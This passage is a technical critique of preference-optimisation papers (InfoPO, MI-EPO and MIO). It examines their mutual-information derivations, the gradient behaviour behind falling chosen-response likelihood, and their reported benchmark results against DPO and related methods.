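$$I(Y;C|X)\;\ge\;\sup_f\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\frac{e^{f(y_i,c_i)}}{e^{f(y_i,c_i)}+\sum_{j=1}^{m}e^{f(y_j,c_j)}}.$$

As usual, the positive pairs $(y_i,c_i)$ come from the joint distribution and the $m$ negatives from the product $p(y|x)\,p(c|x)$. To apply this to a preference pair, they take the chosen response with flag 1 as the positive and the rejected response with flag 0 as the only negative. Dividing the numerator and denominator by the numerator then turns the loss into a logistic function of a difference:

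$$-\log\frac{e^{f(y_w,1)}}{e^{f(y_w,1)}+e^{f(y_l,0)}}=-\log\sigma\big(f(y_w,1)-f(y_l,0)\big).$$

Finally, they choose the implicit reward as the critic, $f(y,c)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}$. The result is exactly the DPO loss.

### Where the argument fails

InfoNCE requires negatives drawn from the product of the marginals, and the DPO loss doesn't use them. Drawing one would mean picking a response at random from all the chosen and rejected responses to the prompt, then tossing a coin for its flag, so half of the negatives would contain a chosen response. The negative in the DPO loss is always a rejected response with its own flag, which is a real pair from the joint distribution. Xiao and colleagues describe the rejected response as a draw from the reference model, but in their UltraFeedback data, other models wrote four responses to each prompt, and the rejected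 response is a random one of the three that GPT-4 did not rate best.

The critic is also unsuitable, because the implicit reward doesn't depend on the flag. If the negatives did come from the product of the marginals, the response in a negative would have the same distribution as the response in the positive. A critic that depends only on the response could then do no better than chance, so $\log K-\mathcal{L}_K$ would never be above zero. If the critic is made to depend on the flag, the loss no longer matches DPO's. For example, if the critic equals the implicit reward when the flag is 1 and its negative when the flag is 0, the loss contains the sum of the two implicit rewards instead of their difference.

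The printed inequality omits the constant $\log K$, so it holds trivially and these problems don't show. With the constant restored ($\log 2$ for DPO), the inequality can fail. In the earlier example with four ranked responses, $\log 2-\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}$ approaches 1 bit, although $I(Y;C|X)$ is only 0.541 bits. In the example of polite responses, the same quantity reaches 0.32 nats, although a single response carries only 0.19 nats of information about its flag.

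DPO and InfoNCE still share a form. With two candidates, InfoNCE is a logistic function of the difference between their scores, which is also the formula of the Bradley–Terry model. This is true for any score, including that of an ordinary RLHF reward model, so the shared form is not specific to DPO.

### Why chosen responses lose probability

Xiao and colleagues wanted a new loss because of a well-known side effect of DPO, which is that chosen responses often become less likely during training. The DPO gradient is

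$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\beta\,\sigma(-\text{margin})\,(g_w-g_l),$$

where $g_w$ and $g_l$ are the gradients of the log-probabilities that the policy gives the chosen and the rejected response.

The pushes on the two responses have equal weight, but the loss depends only on the margin. It can therefore fall while both responses lose probability, as long as the rejected one loses more. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reports that when Pythia-410M, a small language model, was trained on Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogues, the log-likelihood fell by 11.90 for chosen responses and by 26.35 for rejected ones.

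Xiao and colleagues attribute the fall in the chosen response's probability to the size of the gradient. They write $\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_l|x)$ as $\nabla\pi_\theta(y_l|x)/\pi_\theta(y_l|x)$ and argue that it becomes extremely large as the rejected response's probability approaches zero. Because the two responses share some tokens, the update that lowers the rejected response's probability then lowers the chosen one's too.

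But the numerator also shrinks. A language model computes token probabilities by exponentiating a score for each token and dividing by the sum. The gradient of $\log\pi(l)$ with respect to these scores is $1-\pi(l)$ for token $l$ and $-\pi(v)$ for every other token $v$, and its length never exceeds $\sqrt2$. So the push on an improbable token stays bounded, but it doesn't fade even when there is almost no probability left to remove.

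The size of the gradient can't fully explain why the chosen response loses probability. If training could adjust each response's score independently, a DPO step would raise the chosen response's score, lower the rejected one's and leave the others unchanged, so the chosen response would always gain probability. It can lose probability only if the responses share parameters.

An extreme case is a model with one adjustable number, $h$, which controls how affirmative its answers are. Raising $h$ by 1 changes the scores of "Never", "No" and "Yes" by −2, −1 and +1. Their probabilities start at 0.05, 0.90 and 0.05, and we train the model to prefer "No" to "Never", which it can only do by raising $h$. After $h$ rises by 2, "No" is 133 times as likely as "Never", up from 18 times, but its own probability has dropped to 0.25 and that of "Yes" has risen to 0.75. With $\beta=0.1$, the DPO loss has only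 fallen from 0.693 to 0.598, and it keeps falling as $h$ rises further.

Real models behave similarly. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, trained three models of 1 to 8 billion parameters with DPO on a single prompt with one-token answers. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01 on average, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. Shared tokens can't explain this, because each answer was a single token. Razin and colleagues attribute the fall to similarity between the model's internal representations of the two responses. The effect can make a model less safe. Training Llama-3-8B-Instruct to prefer some refusals of unsafe requests over others cut its refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4%. Removing the pairs with the most similar representations prevented this more effectively than adding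 a fine-tuning term on the chosen responses. *DPO-Shift* (2025) also links the fall in the chosen response's probability to similar responses, and finds it on test data as well as training data.

Other work partly supports the emphasis on rejected responses. Lowering one token's probability by gradient descent raises the scores of the others in proportion to their current probabilities, so the most likely token gains most. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) describes this "squeezing effect" and finds that it is stronger when the rejected response is already improbable, which is typical late in DPO training. In the Pythia-410M experiment, the log-likelihood of the model's most likely output rose by 5.85 while that of both responses in the pair fell. This is a good reason to reduce the downward pressure on rejected responses that are already unlikely.

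*Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) also recounts a simple argument that some decline is unavoidable. Averaged over responses from the reference model, $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ equals $-\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\|\pi_\theta)$, which is never positive. If the chosen responses resemble the reference model's typical output, as they may when that model has been fine-tuned on them, their log-probability must fall on average once the policy differs from the reference model. The argument is weaker if the chosen responses are better than typical output.

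### A loss from the NWJ bound

To get a gentler push on rejected responses, Xiao and colleagues turn to NWJ. Adding 1 to the critic in the earlier formula gives an equivalent version, $\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{joint}}[f]-\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{prod}}[e^f]+1$. They again use the chosen response as the positive, the rejected one as the negative and the implicit reward as the critic, now with $\beta=1$. The exponential cancels the logarithm, so for one pair the objective is

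$$\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w|x)}-\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l|x)}+1.$$

Changing the sign and dropping the terms that don't depend on $\theta$ leaves the InfoPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{InfoPO}}=-\log\pi_\theta(y_w|x)+\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l|x)}.$$

With chosen and rejected responses in its two averages, the NWJ objective is a lower bound on the KL divergence from the chosen responses to the rejected ones. Unlike the InfoNCE version, it doesn't require the members of a pair to be independent, because it averages over them separately. It isn't a bound on $I(Y;C|X)$ either, for the same reasons as before. With the correct sampling, a critic that ignores the flag would give at most zero, because $1+f\le e^f$.

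The gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{InfoPO}}=-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w|x)+\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l|x)}\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l|x).$$

At the start of training, the policy equals the reference model and the ratio is 1, so the InfoPO and DPO gradients point in the same direction. Their directions diverge as the rejected response becomes less likely. The table shows how the weights change, relative to their starting values, if the chosen response's probability stays the same and DPO uses $\beta=0.1$.

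| Rejected response's probability, relative to the reference | DPO weight on both responses | InfoPO weight on the rejected response | InfoPO weight on the chosen response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1/10 | 0.89 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 1/1,000 | 0.67 | 0.001 | 1 |
| 1/1,000,000 | 0.40 | 0.000001 | 1 |

DPO keeps pushing down a response that is already a million times less likely than before, while InfoPO has practically stopped doing so and continues to raise the chosen response. In the example with one adjustable number, the InfoPO loss is lowest when "No" has a probability of 0.73 and "Yes" 0.25, so "No" falls from 0.90 but doesn't collapse. This agrees with the training curves in *InfoPO*, which show a smaller decline for chosen responses than under DPO, although the abstract claims that the method prevents the decline.

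The weight can also grow. If training makes a rejected response more likely than it was under the reference model, the ratio exceeds 1 and increases without limit, whereas DPO's weight never exceeds twice its initial value.

For the experiments, Xiao and colleagues changed the formula by replacing the log-probability of each response with its average per token, to counteract a bias towards long responses. They searched over values of $\beta$ from 0.5 to 2. Averaging could remove most of the damping. If the log-probability of a 200-token rejected response has fallen by 20, its probability ratio is about two billionths. But if the reference probability is averaged in the same way, the ratio per token is $e^{-0.1}$, or about 0.90, and with $\beta=1$ the push would have weakened by only a tenth.

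### If rejected responses came from the reference model

The derivation in *InfoPO* treats rejected responses as draws from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. If they were, the method would learn nothing from them. The average of the second term would be

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\left[\frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}\right]=\sum_y\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\,\frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}=\sum_y\pi_\theta(y|x)=1,$$

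as long as the reference model gives every response some probability. A constant has no gradient, so only $-\log\pi_\theta(y_w|x)$ would remain, which is ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses. The second term would add noise to individual batches but no consistent direction.

InfoPO therefore depends on a violation of its own sampling assumption. Let $p_w$ and $p_l$ be the distributions of chosen and rejected responses to a prompt, and suppose every response appears among both. Setting the derivative of the expected loss to zero, subject to the probabilities summing to one, shows that a fully flexible policy would satisfy

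$$\pi_\theta(y|x)=\frac{p_w(y|x)}{\lambda+p_l(y|x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)},$$

where $\lambda$ is the constant that makes the sum equal one. The policy imitates the chosen responses but avoids those that are more common among the rejected responses than in the reference model's output. In the politeness example, 80% of chosen and 20% of rejected responses are polite. If the reference model is polite half the time, the best policy under InfoPO is polite 90% of the time. DPO with $\beta=1$ would give 94% if the two responses in a pair are independent. If the rejected responses were draws from the reference model, InfoPO would give 80%, the same rate as in the chosen responses.

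This also undermines the main theorem of *InfoPO*, which states that minimising the loss minimises the reverse KL divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\|\pi_{\mathrm{chosen}})$, where $\pi_{\mathrm{chosen}}$ is the distribution of chosen responses. Reverse KL favours policies that concentrate on some of the good responses, a property known as mode-seeking. The proof first rewrites the reverse KL problem as reward maximisation with reward $\log(\pi_{\mathrm{chosen}}/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ and a KL penalty. It then notes that the best NWJ critic for telling chosen responses from reference responses is this same log-ratio, and that the best policy satisfies $\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=f^*$. Finally, it substitutes $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ for the critic in the NWJ objective and arrives at

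$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{chosen}}}[-\log\pi_\theta(y|x)]+\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\left[\frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}\right].$$

The last term is 1, and the rest equals $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{chosen}}\|\pi_\theta)$ plus the entropy of the chosen responses, which training can't change. So the expression measures the forward KL divergence, with the arguments in the opposite order. Both divergences are zero when the policy matches the chosen distribution, and the proof relies on this shared optimum. But a policy that can't match it exactly will behave differently depending on which divergence is minimised.

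Suppose the chosen responses are split between two good styles, at 49.5% each, and 1% are nonsense. One available policy gives 98% to one style and 1% each to the other style and nonsense, while another gives all three equal probability. Reverse KL is lower for the concentrated policy, at 0.63 nats against 0.91. Forward KL is lower for the even one, at 0.36 against 1.59, although a third of its output is nonsense. When the rejected responses come from elsewhere, the loss is the forward KL plus a penalty on those responses, which is still not the reverse KL.

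### How the loss performed

For the main comparison, Xiao and colleagues trained Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B on UltraFeedback for one pass over the data, following the configuration of *SimPO* (2024). The SimPO method replaces the implicit reward with the average log-probability per token and needs no reference model. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and the win rate on AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers to 805 questions with GPT-4 Turbo's own. The rows for the starting models and ORPO come from *SimPO*.

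| Method | GSM8K, Mistral | GSM8K, Llama3 | AlpacaEval 2, Mistral | AlpacaEval 2, Llama3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 28.13 | 46.32 | 6.2 | 4.6 |
| DPO | 21.76 | 38.67 | 12.5 | 15.5 |
| SLiC | 33.74 | 48.82 | 8.9 | 13.7 |
| CPO | 33.06 | 46.93 | 8.9 | 8.1 |
| ORPO | 42.15 | 50.04 | 12.2 | 10.6 |
| SimPO | 22.21 | 31.54 | 20.8 | 20.3 |
| InfoPO | 32.07 | 49.13 | 21.6 | 26.6 |

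InfoPO beats DPO by more than 10 points on GSM8K with both models. DPO made both models worse at mathematics, and avoiding this drop accounts for about two thirds of InfoPO's advantage on Mistral and nearly three quarters on Llama3. SLiC, CPO and ORPO also avoid the drop, and all three score higher than InfoPO on Mistral. Each combines a comparison between the two responses with a fine-tuning term on the chosen one, and InfoPO's $-\log\pi_\theta(y_w|x)$ is such a term. *SimPO* suggests that the fine-tuning term explains ORPO's good mathematics results.

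*The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) provides further evidence from a length-normalised version of DPO with a fine-tuning term. The reward of chosen responses stayed between −0.072 and 0.052, while that of rejected responses fell to −14.2. A fine-tuning term can evidently keep the reward of chosen responses near zero without the NWJ bound.

InfoPO is more distinctive in combining good mathematics scores with high win rates. On Llama3, it leads SimPO by 6.3 points on AlpacaEval 2, a large gap given the standard deviations of about 1 point that *SimPO* reports for each win rate. On Mistral, its lead of 0.8 points is within the noise. But these are raw win rates, which tend to favour longer answers, and *InfoPO* does not report answer lengths. Correcting for length can reverse a ranking, as it did in *SimPO*'s tests of Mistral-7B-Instruct, where CPO beat DPO by 28.8% to 24.9% on raw win rate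 but lost by 23.8% to 26.8% after the correction.

Averaging over tokens could account for much of the high win rate. Removing it from SimPO lowered that method's raw win rate with Mistral from 20.8% to 13.2%, close to DPO's 12.5%. InfoPO uses the same averaging and DPO doesn't, so a comparison between them tests at least two changes besides the estimator. Testing InfoPO without the rejected-response term, and DPO with both a fine-tuning term and averaging, would help to separate the causes.

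The baselines also need caution. All the baseline GSM8K and AlpacaEval 2 figures in the table match those in *SimPO* exactly, which suggests that Xiao and colleagues reused them. One figure appears to be a copying error. In a further test, which used new preference pairs generated by the models being trained, they report a GSM8K score of 35.25 for DPO on Mistral-7B-Instruct, against 40.87 for InfoPO. In *SimPO*, 35.25 is SimPO's own score and DPO's is 40.33, so the gain over DPO would be 0.5 points instead of 5.6. On Llama3-8B-Instruct, InfoPO scored 69.75 and DPO 49.81, but the model had scored 68.69 before preference training.

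Small differences in score may disappear when training is repeated. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) compares DPO variants on GSM8K using a model with 1.5 billion parameters and five random seeds. DPO's score had a standard deviation of 2.27 points between seeds, and no variant was significantly better after a correction for multiple comparisons. The paper does not list InfoPO among the leading variants. InfoPO's gains of 10 points over DPO are much larger than this standard deviation, but its differences from SLiC and CPO on GSM8K are at most 2.2 points.

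Xiao and colleagues also trained Pythia-2.8B to summarise Reddit posts and to respond in dialogues, and used GPT-4 to judge the outputs. The figures below are win rates, in percent, against either the model before preference training or the chosen response in the dataset.

| Method | Summaries, against starting model | Summaries, against chosen | Dialogue, against starting model | Dialogue, against chosen |
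|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 71.22 | 57.58 | 69.32 | 59.35 |
| CPO | 73.13 | 58.89 | 72.30 | 63.39 |
| InfoPO | 73.95 | 60.12 | 73.38 | 64.85 |

InfoPO has the best score in every column, but CPO is always within 1.5 points of it. This fits the explanation that much of the benefit comes from fine-tuning on the chosen responses.

These experiments support InfoPO as a practical loss, but none of them measures mutual information, so they can't show that a better estimate of it produced the better scores. Xiao and colleagues leave other estimators to future work. The Jensen–Shannon objective would be a natural candidate because it avoids NWJ's exponential.

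### A multi-objective method that reuses the identity

In July 2026, *Multi-Objective Exploration and Preference Optimization via Mutual Information* adopted the claim that DPO maximises $I(Y;C|X)$ and built a method, MI-EPO, on it. MI-EPO is meant to train a single model to balance several goals, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, according to weights $w$ in its prompt. An earlier method, MO-ODPO, samples random weights for each prompt, generates two responses and uses a separate reward model for each goal to pick the better one. It then sums the goals' DPO losses, weighted by $w$. However, models trained this way often respond similarly to quite different weights.

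MI-EPO keeps these losses and adds one intended to raise $I(Y;W|X)$, the information that a response carries about the weights. The new loss takes a response $y$ generated with weights $w^+$, draws other weights $w^-$ independently, and compares the two:

$$\mathcal{L}_{YW}=-\log\sigma\left(\beta_w\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y|x,w^+)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x,w^+)}-\beta_w\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y|x,w^-)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x,w^-)}\right).$$

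The InfoNCE argument works here because $w^-$ had no influence on the response, so the pair $(y,w^-)$ comes from the product of the marginals, and because the critic depends on both variables. With the constant restored, $\log2-\mathcal{L}_{YW}$ is a valid lower bound on $I(Y;W|X)$, although it can't exceed 0.693 nats. The policy also generates the responses, so training can change the information itself. The update is less direct than the bound suggests. It blocks the gradient through the $w^+$ term, so it only makes the response less likely under the other weights.

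Comparing MI-EPO with MO-ODPO is cleaner than comparing InfoPO with DPO, because setting $\beta_w=0$ turns MI-EPO into MO-ODPO. The experiments measured hypervolume and the average match between the requested weights and the rewards obtained. Hypervolume is larger when a set of trade-offs between the goals is better and more varied.

| Task and model | Hypervolume, MO-ODPO | Hypervolume, MI-EPO | Match, MO-ODPO | Match, MI-EPO |
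|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety, two goals, Alpaca-7B | 1.54 | 2.70 | 0.82 | 1.01 |
| Assistant, two goals, Qwen3-8B | 1.68 | 1.98 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Assistant, three goals, Qwen3-8B | 3.12 | 5.84 | 0.27 | 0.35 |

The paper's text reports a 68.8% improvement in hypervolume on the safety task, but the figures in its table imply 75%. Reward models supplied both the training labels and the test scores, so the results don't show whether people would notice the difference. They do suggest that the added loss makes the model respond more clearly to the requested weights. The DPO part is the same in both methods, so the gains don't depend on the mistaken claim about $I(Y;C|X)$.

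## MIO: RLHF and DPO read through the Donsker–Varadhan bound

In *The Hidden Link Between RLHF and Contrastive Learning*, Lv, Sun and colleagues (2025) make a broader claim than *InfoPO*, arguing that RLHF and DPO both maximise the mutual information between the policy and a "chosen" model, which writes the responses people prefer. They derive the DPO loss from the Donsker–Varadhan (DV) bound, then replace that bound with the Jensen–Shannon (JS) objective to get a new loss, mutual information optimisation (MIO). The derivation doesn't support the claim, because the quantity it bounds doesn't depend on what the policy generates. MIO is still a reasonable loss, and it narrowly beat other methods on most of the benchmarks they tried.

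Lv and colleagues posted *The Hidden Link Between RLHF and Contrastive Learning* in June 2025 and revised it in October. An anonymous version with different theorems and more experiments was submitted to ICLR 2026. ICML 2026 lists a poster titled *The Secret Engine Behind RLHF* with almost the same abstract, so the work was probably accepted there under a new title.

### From the bound to a logistic loss

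Suppose that chosen responses come from a model $\pi_c$ and rejected ones from a model $\pi_r$. The stated aim is to raise $I(\pi_\theta;\pi_c)$ and lower $I(\pi_\theta;\pi_r)$. For a critic $T$, the DV formula gives

$$I(\pi_\theta;\pi_c)=\sup_T\;\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{joint}}[T]-\log\mathbb{E}_{\pi_c}\big[e^{T}\big].$$

Lv and colleagues add the rejected responses inside the logarithm. Since $e^T$ is positive, this can only lower the right-hand side:

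$$I(\pi_\theta;\pi_c)\;\ge\;\sup_T\;\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{joint}}[T]-\log\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi_c}\big[e^{T}\big]+\mathbb{E}_{\pi_r}\big[e^{T}\big]\Big).$$

The sum in the logarithm is twice the average of $e^T$ over the mixture $\bar\pi=\tfrac12\pi_c+\tfrac12\pi_r$. They then estimate every average from a single preference pair, using the chosen response both as the positive and as the sample from $\pi_c$:

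$$\log\frac{e^{T(y_w)}}{e^{T(y_w)}+e^{T(y_l)}}=\log\sigma\big(T(y_w)-T(y_l)\big).$$

Maximising the Donsker–Varadhan bound is the same as training an RLHF reward model, with $T$ as the reward. If $T$ is the implicit reward, maximising the bound is the same as minimising the DPO loss.

This inequality, like the one in *InfoPO*, omits the constant $\log 2$, so it holds trivially. Restoring the constant gives $\log2-\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}$, which bounds the information in the preference label but does not necessarily bound anything about $\pi_c$.

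Using a single pair also changes the quantity. The DV formula takes the logarithm of an average, while the loss averages logarithms, which makes $\log 2-\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}$ higher than the DV value. In the earlier example with four ranked responses, the DV formula with negatives from $\bar\pi$ can't exceed 0.54 bits, but $\log 2-\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}$ approaches 1 bit.

### What two models could share

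Mutual information is defined for two random variables, but the language models $\pi_\theta$ and $\pi_c$ are distributions. $I(\pi_\theta;\pi_c)$ is therefore undefined until one specifies what to sample from each model and how the samples are jointly distributed.

One option is to give both models the same prompt and sample a response from each. Once the prompt is known, the two responses are independent, so they share no information whatever the policy does. Across different prompts they do share information, but the amount doesn't measure agreement. Suppose the prompts are yes-or-no questions, "yes" is correct for half of them, the chosen model is always right, and the rejected model is always wrong. A policy that is always right shares 1 bit with the chosen model's answers and 1 bit with the rejected model's, because either answer reveals the other. A policy that is always wrong also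 shares 1 bit with each.

The appendix of *The Hidden Link* instead pairs each prompt from the dataset with a response from $\pi_c$ as the positive and a response from $\bar\pi$ as the negative. The policy generates neither response, and $\pi_\theta$ appears, in the appendix's words, "only as a marginal over the prompt". If the negatives came from $\pi_c$, as in the first formula above, the positives and negatives would have the same distribution and the mutual information would be zero.

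With negatives from $\bar\pi$, the DV formula without the extra $\log 2$ has a maximum of $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_c\|\bar\pi)$. The appendix correctly derives the critic that attains it:

$$T^*(x,y)=\log\frac{\pi_c(y|x)}{\bar\pi(y|x)}.$$

In the earlier example, where 80% of chosen and 20% of rejected responses are polite, this maximum is 0.19 nats. It depends only on the stored data, so training the policy can't change it.

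The mixture $\bar\pi$ is the distribution of a response picked at random from its pair, so $T^*$ is the pointwise mutual information between that response and the flag $C=1$, which marks it as chosen. The average of $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_c\|\bar\pi)$ and $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_r\|\bar\pi)$ is $I(Y;C|X)$, the quantity that *InfoPO* tried to bound. Sampling negatives from the mixture corrects one mistake in that paper's argument, but the resulting bound would apply to responses and their flags rather than to two models.

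### Replacing the critic

DPO doesn't use $T^*$. Lv and colleagues reject it as impractical, partly because $\pi_c/\bar\pi$ could take extreme values, though this ratio can't exceed 2 because half of the mixture is $\pi_c$. They choose $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_c)$ instead, and so need to show that this matches DPO's $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$.

To do so, they assume that the chosen model reweights the reference model by a reward, $\pi_c=\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,e^{\alpha r}/Z$, where $\alpha>0$ sets the strength of the reweighting. For $r$ they substitute DPO's expression, $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})+\beta\log Z$. This gives

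$$\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_c(y|x)}=(1-\alpha\beta)\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}+\log Z(x)\right].$$

They treat the two log-ratios as proportional and absorb the factor $1-\alpha\beta$ into a constant. But its value matters:

- When $\alpha\beta=1$, the policy equals the chosen model. The factor is zero, so the critic gives every response the same score.
- When $\alpha\beta>1$, the factor is negative, and maximising the objective would favour rejected responses.
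- When $\alpha\beta<1$, the objective favours chosen responses, as DPO does. The chosen model is then a blend of the reference model and the policy, so the policy has already moved past the model it is supposed to approach.

The substitution also makes $\pi_c$ change whenever the policy does, although the chosen responses are fixed. The appendix uses the same factor for rejected responses, which requires the same $\alpha$. With the same reward and $\alpha$, the rejected model would be identical to the chosen one.

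### The reinforcement learning stage of RLHF

Lv and colleagues also try to recover the objective with which RLHF trains the policy once it has a reward model. They keep the reward model as $T$ in the first DV term and put $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_c)$ into the second, which becomes $\log\mathbb{E}[\pi_\theta/\pi_c]$. If the average is over responses from $\pi_c$, as in the original formula, it equals 1 and its logarithm is zero, provided that $\pi_c$ gives every response some probability. They average over the policy's own responses instead, move the logarithm inside the average and replace $\pi_c$ with $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. The result is

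$$\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{joint}}[T]-\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

Moving the logarithm raises the value, so the result need not be a lower bound. The first term is a bigger problem. In the appendix, the joint distribution consists of prompts and chosen responses, so the average score under a frozen reward model is the same for every policy. The best policy would then be the unchanged reference model. In RLHF, the reward can change the policy because it is averaged over responses that the policy generates.

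According to the appendix, the error from moving the logarithm is small when the policy stays close to the reference model, and this is one reason why PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm most associated with RLHF, limits the size of updates. However, PPO limits how far the policy moves from the one that generated the latest batch of responses, which is usually not the reference model.

### The MIO loss

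DPO's loss follows from the RLHF objective without using mutual information, so these gaps don't affect it. MIO may still be a good loss, since a flawed derivation can lead to a useful formula.

Lv and colleagues replaced the DV bound because its estimates have high variance, and they argue that DPO inherits this weakness. In a test on correlated Gaussian variables with one negative sample, the JS objective was not consistently more accurate than MINE, the neural-network version of DV, but its gradients varied much less. This doesn't show that DPO has the same problem, because using a single pair turns DV into a two-candidate InfoNCE loss, in which the weight on each response's log-probability gradient lies between 0 and $\beta$.

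To get MIO, they apply the JS objective with $\pi_c$ as the source of positives and $\bar\pi$ as the source of negatives. Write $u_w$ and $u_l$ for the implicit rewards of the chosen and rejected responses. With those as the critic, the loss for one pair is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{MIO}}=\log(1+e^{-u_w})+\tfrac12\log(1+e^{u_w})+\tfrac12\log(1+e^{u_l}).$$

The chosen response appears twice because it is the positive and also stands for half of the mixture. The derivatives are

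$$\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{MIO}}}{\partial u_w}=\tfrac32\sigma(u_w)-1,\qquad \frac{\partial\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{MIO}}}{\partial u_l}=\tfrac12\sigma(u_l).$$

At the start of training, both implicit rewards are zero and the derivatives are $-\tfrac14$ and $\tfrac14$. The gradient therefore points in the same direction as DPO's and, for the same $\beta$, is half as large. The table shows how the two derivatives change as a response becomes more or less likely. With $\beta=1$, the left column is the response's probability relative to the reference model.

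| $(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})^\beta$ | Upward pull if chosen | Downward push if rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.86 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.33 |
| 4 | −0.20 | 0.40 |

MIO stops raising the chosen response's likelihood and starts lowering it when $\sigma(u_w)=2/3$. At that point the likelihood is $2^{1/\beta}$ times the reference model's, which is twice as high for $\beta=1$ and 1,024 times as high for $\beta=0.1$. Lv and colleagues describe this reversal as protection against overfitting. The reversal comes from the choice of negatives, which makes the JS critic estimate $\log(\pi_c/\bar\pi)$. This quantity can't exceed $\log 2$, so any higher score is an overestimate.

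If the reference model equals the mixture and $\beta=1$, MIO's loss is lowest when the policy equals the chosen model, so MIO amounts to imitating the chosen responses. In the politeness example, MIO would make the policy polite 80% of the time, the same rate as in the chosen responses, while InfoPO would reach 90% and DPO 94%.

In practice, the reversal point also depends on length, because Lv and colleagues average the log-probability over the tokens of a response. The ICLR version lists values of $\beta$ from 5 to 10, which put the reversal at the point where the typical token has become 7% to 15% more likely. Over a response of 200 tokens, even the 7% increase multiplies the total probability by about a million.

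MIO resists the fall in chosen likelihood seen under DPO because its pull on a chosen response depends only on that response's likelihood and strengthens as the likelihood drops. Under DPO, the pull weakens as the rejected response becomes less likely. Lv and colleagues give a different explanation, based on derivatives with respect to probability, and conclude that MIO pushes ever harder on a rejected response as its probability approaches zero. The table shows that the push weakens when the derivative is taken with respect to log-probability.

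The protection is incomplete. The earlier model with one adjustable number can only learn to prefer "No" to "Never" by also making "Yes" more likely. In that model, the MIO loss with $\beta=1$ is lowest when "No" has a probability of 0.71 and "Yes" 0.27. "No" started at 0.90, so it loses about as much probability as under InfoPO.

### Experiments with MIO

Lv and colleagues first compared DPO and MIO on a toy problem from Yan and colleagues. A small neural network receives one of 4 prompts and assigns probabilities to 10 responses. Four of the responses are each the best answer to one prompt, four serve as rejected responses, and two never appear in training. The experimenters varied whether the chosen and rejected responses began with normal or very small probabilities. When the rejected responses began with very small probabilities, DPO lowered the probabilities of chosen and rejected responses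 together. MIO didn't lower them together under any of the four combinations of starting probabilities. The network saw the same few examples many times, whereas preference training of a language model often uses each example only once.

They then trained Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback. The implicit rewards of the chosen responses rose under MIO and fell under DPO. The table shows scores on eight tests of mathematics and reasoning, including medical questions (MultiMedQA) and long narrative puzzles (MuSR). KTO, the strongest competitor on several of these tests, learns from single responses marked good or bad.

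| Benchmark | Before preference training | DPO | MIO | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks MATH | 0.14 | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.19 (SimPO) |
| Minerva Math | 8.80 | 8.14 | 9.08 | 10.38 (KTO) |
| MultiMedQA | 49.03 | 49.21 | 49.82 | 49.76 (KTO) |
| MathQA | 29.91 | 30.72 | 30.96 | 30.93 (SimPO) |
| GSM8K | 32.29 | 36.47 | 40.16 | 41.75 (KTO) |
| AQuA-RAT | 19.29 | 19.69 | 24.83 | 24.80 (ORPO) |
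| MATH-Hard | 2.72 | 2.72 | 3.57 | 3.43 (KTO) |
| MuSR | 39.94 | 43.65 | 43.42 | 43.65 (DPO) |

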